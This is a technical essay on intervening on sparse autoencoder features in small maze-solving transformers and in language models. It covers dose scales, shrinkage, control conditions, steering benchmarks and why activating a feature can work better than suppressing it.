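Zero is the obvious value for switching a connection off, because the connection's feature is normally zero when the connection is absent. There is no equally obvious value for switching it on, and Spies and colleagues describe their choice in two ways. In the main text, they describe it as the largest value the feature reached in a small dataset. In an appendix, they refer to "calculating new activations based on the modified input", which sounds like an interchange intervention, with the value taken from a maze that contains the connection.

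These procedures differ because a feature's maximum over the dataset is the same number for every maze, while a calculated value can change from one maze to the next. The maximum is also at least as large as the feature's value in any maze of the dataset. The two descriptions would agree if the small dataset consisted of the modified mazes and the researchers took the maximum over it, but the researchers don't say that they did this. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one procedure and should report which one they used.

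The maximum also depends on the dataset, since a larger sample can only raise it. *AxBench* took its maxima from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, but also tried maxima from its own evaluation data. A high percentile would be more stable, as would the average activation over positions where what the feature represents is present. For a feature with a clear meaning, such as one connection in a maze, this average is easy to compute and closer than the maximum to what the later layers usually receive.

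For comparison, Spies and colleagues also switched features on with a fixed value of 10. This was mostly less effective than the main procedure, and they conclude that the networks are sensitive to the size of the feature. That is probably right, but the relative strength of a fixed value differs between the two networks. For the connection (4,4) ↔ (4,5), the largest values they show are 4.665 in Terry and 12.012 in Stan. A value of 10 is about 2.1 times Terry's maximum and 0.8 times Stan's, so it is too high for Terry and slightly low for Stan. Other connections may have other maxima. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the edits failed more often because they were too strong or too weak.

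Language-model experiments often use much larger values. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real error and predicted the output that working code would have given. They found that useful values often lie outside the observed range, but that extreme values produce nonsense.

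Tuning the value is reasonable when the aim is to control a model, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found it necessary. It gives weaker evidence about how the network normally works. If a connection feature changes Terry's route only at five times its natural value, the network may respond to the feature's direction without normally relying on it. A researcher who searches for the value that gives the expected route should at least do so on mazes that aren't used to test the claim.

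### A scale for the dose

Raw feature values are hard to compare between networks, or even between features. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced a scale that solves this by using the natural difference between two inputs as the unit. They developed it to study how other components of a language model react when a researcher disturbs one.

Take an input and its partner, such as a maze without a connection and the same maze with it. Let $a$ be the component's value on the input and $a'$ its value on the partner. The midpoint and the difference are

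$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a,$$

and the dose of an intervention that sets the component to $v$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is +1 for the unedited run, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 for a full swap to the partner's value. Doses below −1 overshoot that value. Ahmad and colleagues also use $k = (1 - \lambda)/2$, which is easier to read because it is the fraction of the natural difference that the edit applies.

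Suppose that a feature is 0 when a connection is absent and 4 when it is present. Starting from the maze without the connection, $m = 2$ and $\Delta = 4$. Setting the feature to 4 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(2 - 4)}{4} = -1,$$

a full swap, while setting it to 10 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(2 - 10)}{4} = -4.$$

Starting from the maze with the connection, $\Delta$ is −4, and clamping the feature to 0 gives

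$$\lambda = \frac{2(2 - 0)}{-4} = -1.$$

Suppression to zero and activation to the natural value are therefore equally strong on this scale.

The same calculation works for the published experiments if the largest observed value stands in for the natural one.

| Intervention | Dose $\lambda$ | Fraction of natural difference $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Terry, (4,4) ↔ (4,5) set to 10 | −3.3 | 2.1 |
| Stan, (4,4) ↔ (4,5) set to 10 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
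| Claude 3 Sonnet, absent code-error feature set to 3 times its maximum | −5 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, absent bridge feature set to 10 times its maximum | −19 | 10 |

Setting a component to zero does not always produce a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zeroing a neuron gives a different dose on each prompt, because the neuron's value for the opposite case is usually not zero. Some SAE features have the same problem. If feature 1422 were at 1.5 after one kind of connection and 0.5 after another, setting it to zero would be a dose of −2 for the first kind. Copying the 0.5 from an input of the second kind would give the intended dose of −1.

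Ahmad and colleagues applied a range of doses in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Between +1 and −1, the contributions of most of the later components they tested changed roughly linearly with the dose. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. Their components were neurons and directions computed from the weights, so SAE features in a maze network may not respond the same way. Their design is still worth copying, because a handful of doses from +1 to −1, with a few beyond, would show whether Terry's route changes near the natural value or only far past it. It would also help to record the probability of the relevant next cell, which can shift gradually even when the route doesn't change.

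The scale doesn't account for the number of positions edited, so a dose of −1 at all 24 semicolons can be a much larger intervention than a dose of −1 at one. The scale also describes only the edited feature, and the rest of the vector may be unnatural even when that feature's value is natural. In Terry, the values of all active features at a position sum to 10.7 on average, so setting one absent feature to 10 nearly doubles the total.

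### How shrinkage distorts the values

All of these calculations use the SAE's feature activations, which tend to be too low because the sparsity penalty causes shrinkage.

The size of the effect is easy to derive for a feature with true strength $g$ that doesn't interfere with any other. Let $a$ be the value in the SAE's code and $c$ the weight of the sparsity penalty, which avoids confusion with the dose $\lambda$. Training minimizes

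$$(g - a)^2 + c\,a.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = g - c/2$. The shortfall is the same for strong and weak features, so weak ones lose a larger share of their value, and any feature with a true strength below $c/2$ disappears. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, average the squared error over the $n$ dimensions of the stream. This makes the penalty relatively more important, and the result becomes

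$$a = g - \frac{cn}{2}.$$

With a sparsity weight of 0.01 and 512 dimensions, the first formula gives a shortfall of 0.005 for the maze SAEs and the second gives 2.56. Spies and colleagues don't specify which they used, but their low reconstruction error makes the larger figure very unlikely. Terry's error was 2.87 × 10⁻⁴. Even if that is an average over the 512 dimensions, the total squared error is only about 0.15. If 21 active features share this error and their directions are nearly orthogonal and of length one, it allows a typical shortfall of about 0.08, or 2% of the largest value shown for (4,4) ↔ (4,5). For Stan, the figure is about 0.11. Shrinkage is therefore probably a minor problem in these two networks.

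Shrinkage can be much worse in language models. Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with the same dimensions as the maze SAEs. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors. The amount of shrinkage also varied with how often a feature was active, which the simple formula leaves out.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) measured the same ratio in GPT-2 small. For standard SAEs at three depths, it was 0.98, 0.92 and 0.91, excluding the first token. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its internal activity, it fell to 0.67, 0.31 and 0.15. Vectors this short can still give nearly the right output because the model normalizes the stream's length before each component uses it. But a feature value from such an SAE would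 be far too small to add to the full-length stream.

Shrinkage weakens activation, but whether it also weakens suppression depends on the type of edit. Suppose that a feature's true strength is 4.5 and the SAE registers 4. Setting an absent feature to 4 then gives a true dose of −0.78 instead of −1. Suppression that keeps the SAE's error is also incomplete, because subtracting 4 leaves 0.5 in the stream. Suppression inside the reconstruction doesn't leave this remainder, because the edit discards the error, which includes the missing 0.5. The maze experiments used the reconstruction, so shrinkage would have weakened only activation and can't explain why activation worked better than suppression.

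Researchers can reduce shrinkage after training or avoid much of it during training. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each feature an adjustable scale, and trained the scales and the decoder without the sparsity penalty. This lowered the squared error by about 9% and recovered 24% of the performance the language model lost when reconstructions replaced its activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the SAE so that separate steps determine which features are active and how strong they are.

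For mazes, researchers can also estimate the natural difference without the SAE's value. They can compare the residual stream at matching semicolons with and without the connection, average the difference over many mazes, and measure its length along $d$. In Terry, where one feature carries each connection, that length should be close to the feature's average value when the connection is present, and a clear gap would reveal shrinkage. In Stan, the length would also include any part of feature 1422 that points along $d$.

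## Scoring an intervention against an edited maze

When a researcher switches on feature 250 in Terry, the intervention counts as successful only if the network then produces the correct path for the edited maze, which is the original maze with one connection added or removed. A different path isn't enough, because a network that the intervention has merely damaged will also take different paths.

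Spies and colleagues illustrate this with the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). They draw the correct path through the edited maze beside Terry's path with feature 250 switched on. The correct path depends only on the maze, so nobody can adjust the criterion after seeing the output.

### A maze with six cells

A maze with two rows and three columns is small enough to check by hand. Its five connections form a U lying on its side:

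```
(0,0) — (0,1) — (0,2)
                  |
(1,0) — (1,1) — (1,2)
```

From (0,0) to (1,0), the only path runs through all six cells and takes five steps. Adding the connection (0,1) ↔ (1,1) shortens the path to three steps: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0). If a researcher raises the feature for that connection and the network writes exactly this path, the intervention succeeds. If the network steps straight from (0,0) to (1,0), its path has changed but goes through a wall in both mazes, so the intervention fails. It also fails if the network uses the new connection and then turns the wrong way, to (1,2). This last kind of failure is worth recording separately because the edit evidently had some effect.

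The old five-step path is harder to judge. Adding a connection leaves that path open, though it is no longer the shortest. Stan and Terry were trained on mazes without loops, which have only one path from origin to target, so their training didn't require them to prefer the shorter of two paths. A network could therefore have the new connection in its map and still take the old path. Counting this as a failure is the sensible convention, but it makes a failed activation fairly weak evidence against a map. The problem affects every useful activation test on these mazes, because the origin and target already have a path between them, and a new connection can only change the route by creating a second path, which forms a loop.

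The choice of origin and target matters too. From (0,0) to (0,1), the added connection changes nothing, so the network gives the right answer whether or not the edit reached its map. The six cells form 15 pairs, and only four of them give a clear test:

| Effect of adding (0,1) ↔ (1,1) | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest path changes | 4 | (0,0) to (1,0), from five steps to three |
| A second path ties with the old one | 4 | (0,1) to (1,2), two steps either way |
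| The shortest path stays the same | 7 | (0,0) to (0,1), one step |

A network that ignored the edit would score 7 out of 15, or 47%, if the researcher included every pair. If the researcher also accepted either path in a tie, the network would score 73%. The test should therefore use only pairs whose correct path changes.

Even a success from (0,0) to (1,0) could have a simpler explanation than a map, which is that the edit made (1,1) more likely after (0,1). The path has to start with (0,1) anyway, and the target is one step from (1,1). Adding the maze's other missing connection, (0,0) ↔ (1,0), allows a better test. The original path from (0,1) to (1,0) goes right and takes four steps around the U, but the new shortest path goes left and takes two. The first step has to change before the network reaches the new connection, and an edit that only raised the probability of (1,0) after (0,0)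 wouldn't change that step. An edit that made (0,0) and (1,0) more likely everywhere could still explain the result. In larger mazes, researchers can rule this out too by choosing cases where the two routes split at least two steps before the new connection.

A fair test of suppression must start from a maze with an extra connection, because removing a connection from a maze without loops either separates the origin from the target or leaves the path unchanged. In the original maze, for example, removing (0,2) ↔ (1,2) cuts the top row off from the bottom row, which leaves no path from (0,0) to (1,0) and so no correct answer. Adding (0,1) ↔ (1,1) to the list shortens the correct path to three steps. When the researcher then sets that connection's feature to zero, the network should return to the five-step path.

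### The published protocol

Spies and colleagues intervened on 200 examples for each connection feature and scored only those the network had solved before the edit. This filter makes sense because when the network failed the original maze, its path after the edit is hard to interpret. At Terry's accuracy of 94.3%, about 189 of 200 ordinary mazes would pass the filter. A success rate near 50% on 189 examples has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a gap of less than ten points between two connections could easily be due to chance.

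They call an intervention accurate if it leads the model to "act accordingly". The drawing of the path through the edited maze suggests that the whole path had to match, but the phrase could also mean a looser rule, such as passing through the added connection. They don't explain how they treated ties or cases that the edit should not affect. If unaffected cases stayed in the sample, ineffective edits would look better than they were. Activation succeeded more often than suppression, and a repeat of that comparison should use equally informative cases for both.

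The filter also doesn't check whether the network can solve the edited maze when given it as text. If the network can't, a failed intervention may only reflect the network's limits. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) pair every input with a fixed counterfactual input, which has the same role as the edited maze, and they expect a model to do well on both versions of a task. For suppression, the edited maze is ordinary and the starting maze is the difficult one. Stan can't handle the longer list that the starting maze's extra connection requires, so it fails before any intervention.

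Running the edited maze as text would also give a finer measure than success or failure. Suppose that the network in the six-cell maze has just reached (0,1), where the old route continues to (0,2) and the new one to (1,1). Let $m$ be the network's logit for (1,1) minus its logit for (0,2), a logit being the raw score that the network gives a token. Then

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{edit}} - m_{\text{orig}}}{m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{orig}}}$$

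compares the effect of the intervention with the effect of listing the connection in the input. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio of this form to score circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. If $m$ is −6 in the original maze and 4 with the connection in the text, an edit that raises it to 1 gives $r = 0.7$ and changes the path. An edit that raises it only to −1 gives $r = 0.5$ and leaves the path alone. A count of successful paths would treat the second edit as if it had done nothing.

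### What each control rules out

A network might also reach the edited maze's path for reasons unrelated to the chosen feature. Five controls address the main possibilities, but the maze study fully reports only one.

| Control | Possibility it rules out | Reported for Stan and Terry? |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SAE reconstruction | Errors in the reconstruction changed the path | Yes |
| Random feature, edit of equal size | Any push this large has the same effect | No |
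| Feature for another connection | Any connection feature has the same effect | No |
| Simple direction found without an SAE | The result depends on using an SAE (if the direction works equally well) | Only a mention that edits with probes had failed |
| Cases the edit should not affect | The edit disrupts the network's behaviour in general | No |

The edits with a fixed value of 10 and the run with the stream set to zero can't replace the missing controls, because neither compares the chosen feature with another direction.

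A sentiment experiment shows how to build the first control into every measurement. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features. For each feature they tested, they ran the model with the feature set to zero, with the feature raised, and with the unedited reconstruction. They then measured how far each edit moved the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" from its value under the unedited reconstruction.

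Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attribution methods, which estimate a feature's importance without intervening, could predict the effects of steering. Three such methods agreed fairly well with each other in a small neural classifier, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But across 116 features, their importance scores correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effects of steering, and the methods could not reliably predict the direction of an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between such methods cannot replace an intervention.

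They also edited the text, either deleting the one sentiment word in a sentence or adding a sentiment clause to a neutral one. The logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the measurement worked moderately well for both. The attribution methods were much better at finding the features changed by insertions than those changed by deletions, with best scores of 0.792 and 0.520 respectively, where random guessing scores 0.5. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and they warn against reading a failed ablation as proof that no feature carries the effect. Their explanation is a guess, and the experiment covers one model, one SAE and one task. The warning still seems right for mazes, since zeroing one feature tests only that feature.

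As a control, the researcher would pick a random feature that is normally zero at the semicolons and set it to the value used for the connection feature, at the same positions. All feature directions have length one, so the two edits move the residual stream equally far. Tan and colleagues used a random direction of equal length as the control in their benchmark. A random feature is probably a stricter control, because the SAE learned its directions from the network's own activity and later layers are more likely to respond to them. Repeating the test with several random features would show how often changing an arbitrary feature produces the edited maze's path.

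A feature for another connection is an even stricter control, because it should also change the route, but differently. In the six-cell maze, raising the feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) should take the network from (0,0) to (1,0) in one step, while raising the feature for (0,1) ↔ (1,1) should produce the three-step path. If either feature produced either path, the edits might just be making the network more likely to cross walls. The full control is a grid with one row for each edited feature and one column for each edited maze, where successes should fall almost entirely on the diagonal. For Stan, feature 1422 should have its own row, because it appears in the code for every connection.

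### Comparisons with simpler methods

Unlike the other controls, the one without an SAE tests whether the SAE is necessary. If a simpler direction changed the route equally well, the connection would still have a causal role in the network, but researchers wouldn't need an SAE to show it. Two benchmarks from 2025 suggest this outcome is quite possible.

*AxBench* tested how well different methods make two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 include a given concept in their answers. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers drew ten instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and evaluated it on the other five. A second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the final score was their harmonic mean. A zero on any rating makes the final score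 zero, so a method can't score well by filling its answers with the concept if they ignore the instruction or aren't fluent.

On average across both models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894 and SAE features scored 0.165. The difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, scored 0.239 and beat the SAE in 58.7% of comparisons. Linear probes scored 0.098.

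The most relevant result for mazes is that probes detected concepts as well as differences in means did, but were much worse at steering. Spies and colleagues justify using SAEs partly by the earlier failure of probe directions, and probes seem to be an unusually weak baseline. A better baseline would be the difference in mean activation between semicolons with and without a given connection. In Terry, steering with this difference may well be as effective as steering with the connection feature. In Stan, it would move both features in their natural proportion, which would help test whether the compositional code explains why earlier edits failed.

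*AxBench* also tried choosing SAE features by how well they classified labelled examples, much as the decision trees do for mazes. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Similarly, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that in a small artificial setting, SAEs produced meaningful features but interventions on them did not have the intended effects.

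*MIB* comes closer to the maze test because it uses interchange interventions and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled pairs of inputs to learn the directions to swap, performed best at locating causal variables. SAE features did no better than the individual coordinates of the model's activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear transformations brought substantial further improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

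Defenders of SAEs replied that the benchmarks had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. They estimate which tokens a feature promotes by comparing its direction with the model's output vocabulary. They then strongly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable those tokens become. Few of the features they sampled from Gemma 2 scored highly as both input and output features, and output features were mostly in later layers.

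Discarding features with low output scores improved steering considerably. The table gives results for the larger Gemma model on the *AxBench* concepts. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1 is a direction that *AxBench* trained both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
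| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features explains only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues attribute to it. Their SAE scores were already higher than those in *AxBench* before they discarded any features, perhaps because they scaled their edits differently. Selection improved on their own unfiltered results by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total gain came before any selection. Each *AxBench* concept also comes from one SAE feature, so discarding a feature presumably discards its concept. The filtered SAE score would then cover a more favourable set of concepts than the scores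 for LoRA and prompting.

Choosing features by output score would also be a mistake in a maze experiment. A high output score means that a feature directly promotes certain tokens, which is the simpler explanation that a test for a map has to rule out. A connection feature should ideally have a low output score and change the maze route indirectly, through its effect on later layers.

Later work supports the view that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs, but points to a different reason than Arad and colleagues gave. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to user-assigned tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, these features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests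 that better labels mattered more.

Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison is also weakened by its use of the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which tested different concepts. Prompting improved on their new labels too, so these concepts may have been easier. They describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to a model and recommend SAEs mainly for research.

How best to choose features is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that the features with the best statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features with directions similar to a probe's often steered about equally well, so adding related features could help.

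SAE-based steering has beaten prompting in one narrow task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tried to make models ask one of seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. On a Gemma model, steering did better than prompting for five of the seven types while keeping the questions well formed. This is evidence that SAEs can be useful for control. It has little bearing on whether any single feature represents one thing, because each steering vector combined 100 features, which the method selected using thousands of example questions of each type.

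The original verdict on SAEs was too harsh, but they outperform only some simple baselines, and only on some tasks. This dispute is a good reason to include a difference-in-means baseline for the maze networks, since it takes almost no compute.

### Side effects and changes in the data

The last control uses pairs of cells whose path should stay the same after the edit, which can't be used to measure success. For example, adding (0,1) ↔ (1,1) should not change the path from (0,0) to (0,1), so if the network takes a different path after the edit, the intervention has side effects. In the six-cell maze, seven of the 15 pairs can be used for this control. A full report would give the success rate on pairs whose path should change and the error rate on pairs whose path should not.

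Side effects vary from feature to feature, and researchers can partly predict them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four language models. Duan added each feature's direction to the stream in many different contexts and took two measurements. The first was stability, which is high if the feature changes the output in the same way everywhere. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits in context $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change, then

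$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|.$$

The second measure was collateral, defined as the number of features in a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

A simple approximation explains why some features should disturb others. If $u_j$ is the value of a later feature and $h$ is the stream, adding $\alpha d$ changes that feature by roughly

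$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h u_j \cdot d.$$

A direction that overlaps with many of the directions to which later features are sensitive will therefore move many of them at once. Duan used properties such as this overlap, measured without any intervention, to predict which unseen features would be clean and which would be messy. Duan then steered with both groups in new contexts:

| Model | Stability, clean against messy | Collateral, clean against messy |
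|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 against 0.538 | 3.49 against 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 against 0.803 | 0.68 against 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 against 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 against 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 against 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 against 0.281 |

The predictions were better than chance but far from dependable, and they improved both measures only in GPT-2. The best predictor of how many later features moved also varied by model. In GPT-2, it was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of other features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama, it was the feature's direct effect on the output. The groups were small, with 25 to 32 features each, and Duan used the same intervention strength in all four models, which may have been a much larger change in some than in others. Still, stability was low in Gemma and Llama, where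 even the supposedly clean features changed the output in rather different ways from one context to the next.

If feature overlap matters in mazes as it does in GPT-2, intervening on Stan's connection features should cause more side effects than intervening on Terry's, because Stan's seem to overlap with feature 1422. This would be easy to check on the unaffected pairs.

Averaging over one type of input can also hide the fact that a feature works only on that type. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many SAE interventions affect several behaviours at once and work inconsistently on similar inputs, and that several features can influence the same behaviour with no clear way to decide which one is responsible. They add that interventions often fail when the data changes. In their main example, a feature for refusing requests, found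 in chat conversations, failed to generalize to ordinary web text. Their position paper relies on earlier experiments, so it can't establish how common these failures are.

The maze experiments involve a change of this kind even though every input is a maze. Spies and colleagues presumably identified the connection features on mazes without loops, but every fair suppression test starts from a maze with a loop. When activation succeeds, the network must also plan in a maze with a loop, though the input text doesn't list the connection that creates it. If an intervention fails, the feature may have no effect on the route, or the network may be bad at choosing between two routes. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could first give Terry mazes with loops as text and record how often it takes the shorter path.

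## Why switching a feature on can work better than switching it off

Terry took the intended route more often when Spies and colleagues switched a connection feature on than when they switched one off, a result they call surprising. It matters beyond mazes because researchers often zero a feature to find out whether a network needs it. If switching a feature off regularly fails to change the route even though switching it on can, that test will miss features that matter.

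The abstract presents the asymmetry as a general finding, but only the results from Terry support it. In Stan, activation worked in 35% of cases and every suppression test failed. We can't learn anything about Stan's features from those failures, because Stan couldn't solve the mazes with the extra connection even before the edit.

They also raise a question about Terry's score. Spies and colleagues counted only examples that the network had originally solved. If Stan solved none of the mazes with an extra connection, no suppression example should have passed this filter, and Stan's success rate should be undefined rather than zero. The researchers may have applied the filter to the maze without the extra connection. Terry's suppression score would then include mazes with a loop that Terry may have failed when given them as plain text. This could lower the score, because a network disrupted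 by the loop will probably fail whatever happens to the feature. It could also raise the score, because a network that takes the old route despite the extra connection will count as a success even if the edit did nothing.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on the presence of connectivity cues than on their absence. Taken literally, this doesn't explain the result, because if Terry relies on a feature being present, removing it should change the route. The suggestion explains the result only if the network has more than one cue for the same connection, so that adding one cue opens the connection but removing one leaves it open.

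Suppose the later layers treat a connection as open when the total evidence for it exceeds 1. The connection feature supplies 1.5, and a second source supplies 1.2.

| State | Feature | Second source | Total | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection listed | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Listed, feature switched off | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Not listed, feature switched on | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |

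Here, switching the feature on works and switching it off fails, even though the feature is the stronger of the two sources. With a threshold of 2, the result reverses, because the feature's 1.5 can't open the connection alone and the other source's 1.2 can't keep it open alone. Interpretability researchers call the low-threshold arrangement an OR gate, and Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work in which searches that disrupt parts of a network missed components in such gates. To explain Terry's asymmetry this way, someone would have to find the second source, but they should first rule out the simpler possibility that the two edits differed in size.

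### Twenty-four semicolons against one

Activation set the feature at every semicolon, while suppression changed it at only one, because it was already zero at the others. Setting Terry's feature for (4,4) ↔ (4,5) to its largest published value, 4.665, at all 24 semicolons of a full 5×5 maze adds about 112 in total, whereas suppression removes at most 4.665.

Switching the feature on probably also changed its value at each semicolon by more than switching it off did. If the feature is typically at 3.5 when the connection is present and at zero when it is absent, the natural difference is 3.5. Setting the feature to its maximum changes it by 1.33 times that amount, while setting it to zero changes it by exactly that amount.

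Repeating the added connection across semicolons could help activation. When Terry reaches (1,2), a later attention head that retrieves this cell's connections will probably favour semicolons whose connection includes (1,2). Every cell in a full maze has at least one such semicolon, and after the edit they all carry the added connection too, so the head retrieves it whichever one it attends to. If the only copy were at the semicolon of a distant connection, the head might never attend to it.

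The runs with a fixed value of 10 can't test this idea, because they changed the strength at each semicolon but not the number of semicolons. Spies and colleagues report no runs that activated the feature at only some of the semicolons, so their paper leaves this explanation untested, even though it would be the easiest one to test.

An experiment on an image classifier suggests that the number of positions matters for suppression as well. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected eight SAE features and suppressed each one at the image location where it was most active. This had almost no effect on the classifier's output. Suppressing the features at all locations had a larger effect, but still a small one compared with blurring the image. An image feature can be active in many places, so researchers can strengthen its suppression by covering more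 of them. A maze connection normally has only one semicolon, so researchers would have to reduce the activation to make the two maze edits equal.

### Other places where the connection survives

Completely suppressing the feature at the semicolon still leaves the connection in the text. Suppose the list contains `(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;` with the semicolon at position $4k$ and the two cells at positions $4k-3$ and $4k-1$. Spies and colleagues edit the residual stream after the first layer only at position $4k$, so the vectors at the other two positions still identify the cells, and five more layers can use those vectors.

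Later layers could recover the connection in at least two ways. A head in the second layer could attend from the semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, as Terry's first-layer heads do, and write the connection into the stream again. Or the vector at the second cell may already contain the pair, if a first-layer head there attended two places back to the first cell. Rotary embeddings should make both routes fairly easy for Terry, because they give every layer's attention direct access to the distance between tokens. Spies and colleagues studied first-layer attention from the semicolons, so they tested neither route.

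Activation meets no comparable resistance because the input lists only the connections that exist, so no token directly contradicts an added one. This makes the suggestion about presence and absence more concrete by attributing the asymmetry to the input format rather than to a preference in the network. If that is right, raising features should still work better than zeroing them in a network trained on lists of walls. Raising a wall feature would close a connection and zeroing it would open one, so closing connections would be the easier change in that network.

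Other SAE features at the same semicolon could also preserve the connection, even if the decision trees didn't select them. Researchers could check this by removing feature 250 from the data and training a new tree on the remaining 2,047 features, which requires no interventions. If the new tree predicted (1,2) ↔ (1,3) much better than chance, zeroing feature 250 would have left some of the information in place. They could then remove the new tree's features too and repeat until accuracy fell to 50%.

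The image classifier fits this pattern. After accounting for reconstruction error, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that none of the selected features is decisive on its own. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features, which would also explain why zeroing a single feature often does little.

In Terry, a suppressed behaviour is less likely to survive in the SAE error, the part of the stream that the SAE leaves unexplained, because Spies and colleagues discarded the error and passed on only the edited reconstruction. The risk is serious in experiments that keep the error, since Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can survive there.

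### Self-repair and counterweights

A network can also lose a component and still behave much as before because other components compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. A well-known case comes from GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When researchers removed them, backup heads did some of the copying instead, and heads that had been lowering the correct name's score lowered it less. Other researchers found a similar effect between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

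If later layers in Terry compensated for a missing connection feature, suppressing that feature would fail more often. Whether this also explains why switching a feature on can work better than switching it off depends on how the compensation works.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of it isn't a reaction to the damage. In each of the four language models they studied, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. They edited these neurons at doses from +1 (unedited) to −1 (a full swap) and beyond, and at each dose measured the contribution of other directions in the network, such as single neurons in later layers.

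To measure a direction's contribution $E$, they first recorded the margin by which the model preferred the right verdict. Then they replaced the direction's value with the one it takes on the opposite statement, in a model altered by the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive $E$ means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. For doses between +1 and −1, they describe the nearly linear response as

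$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the contribution that remains when the core carries no information about the verdict ($\lambda = 0$), and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the direction depends on the core. A direction with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which opposes it. For example, with own = 0.4 and $\gamma = -1$, the contribution is −0.6 in the unedited model, 0.4 at the midpoint and 1.4 after a full swap. On this account, the direction's dependence on the core stayed the same, and its opposition shrank along with the core's signal. Someone who compared only the first and last values might instead conclude that a backup mechanism had become active.

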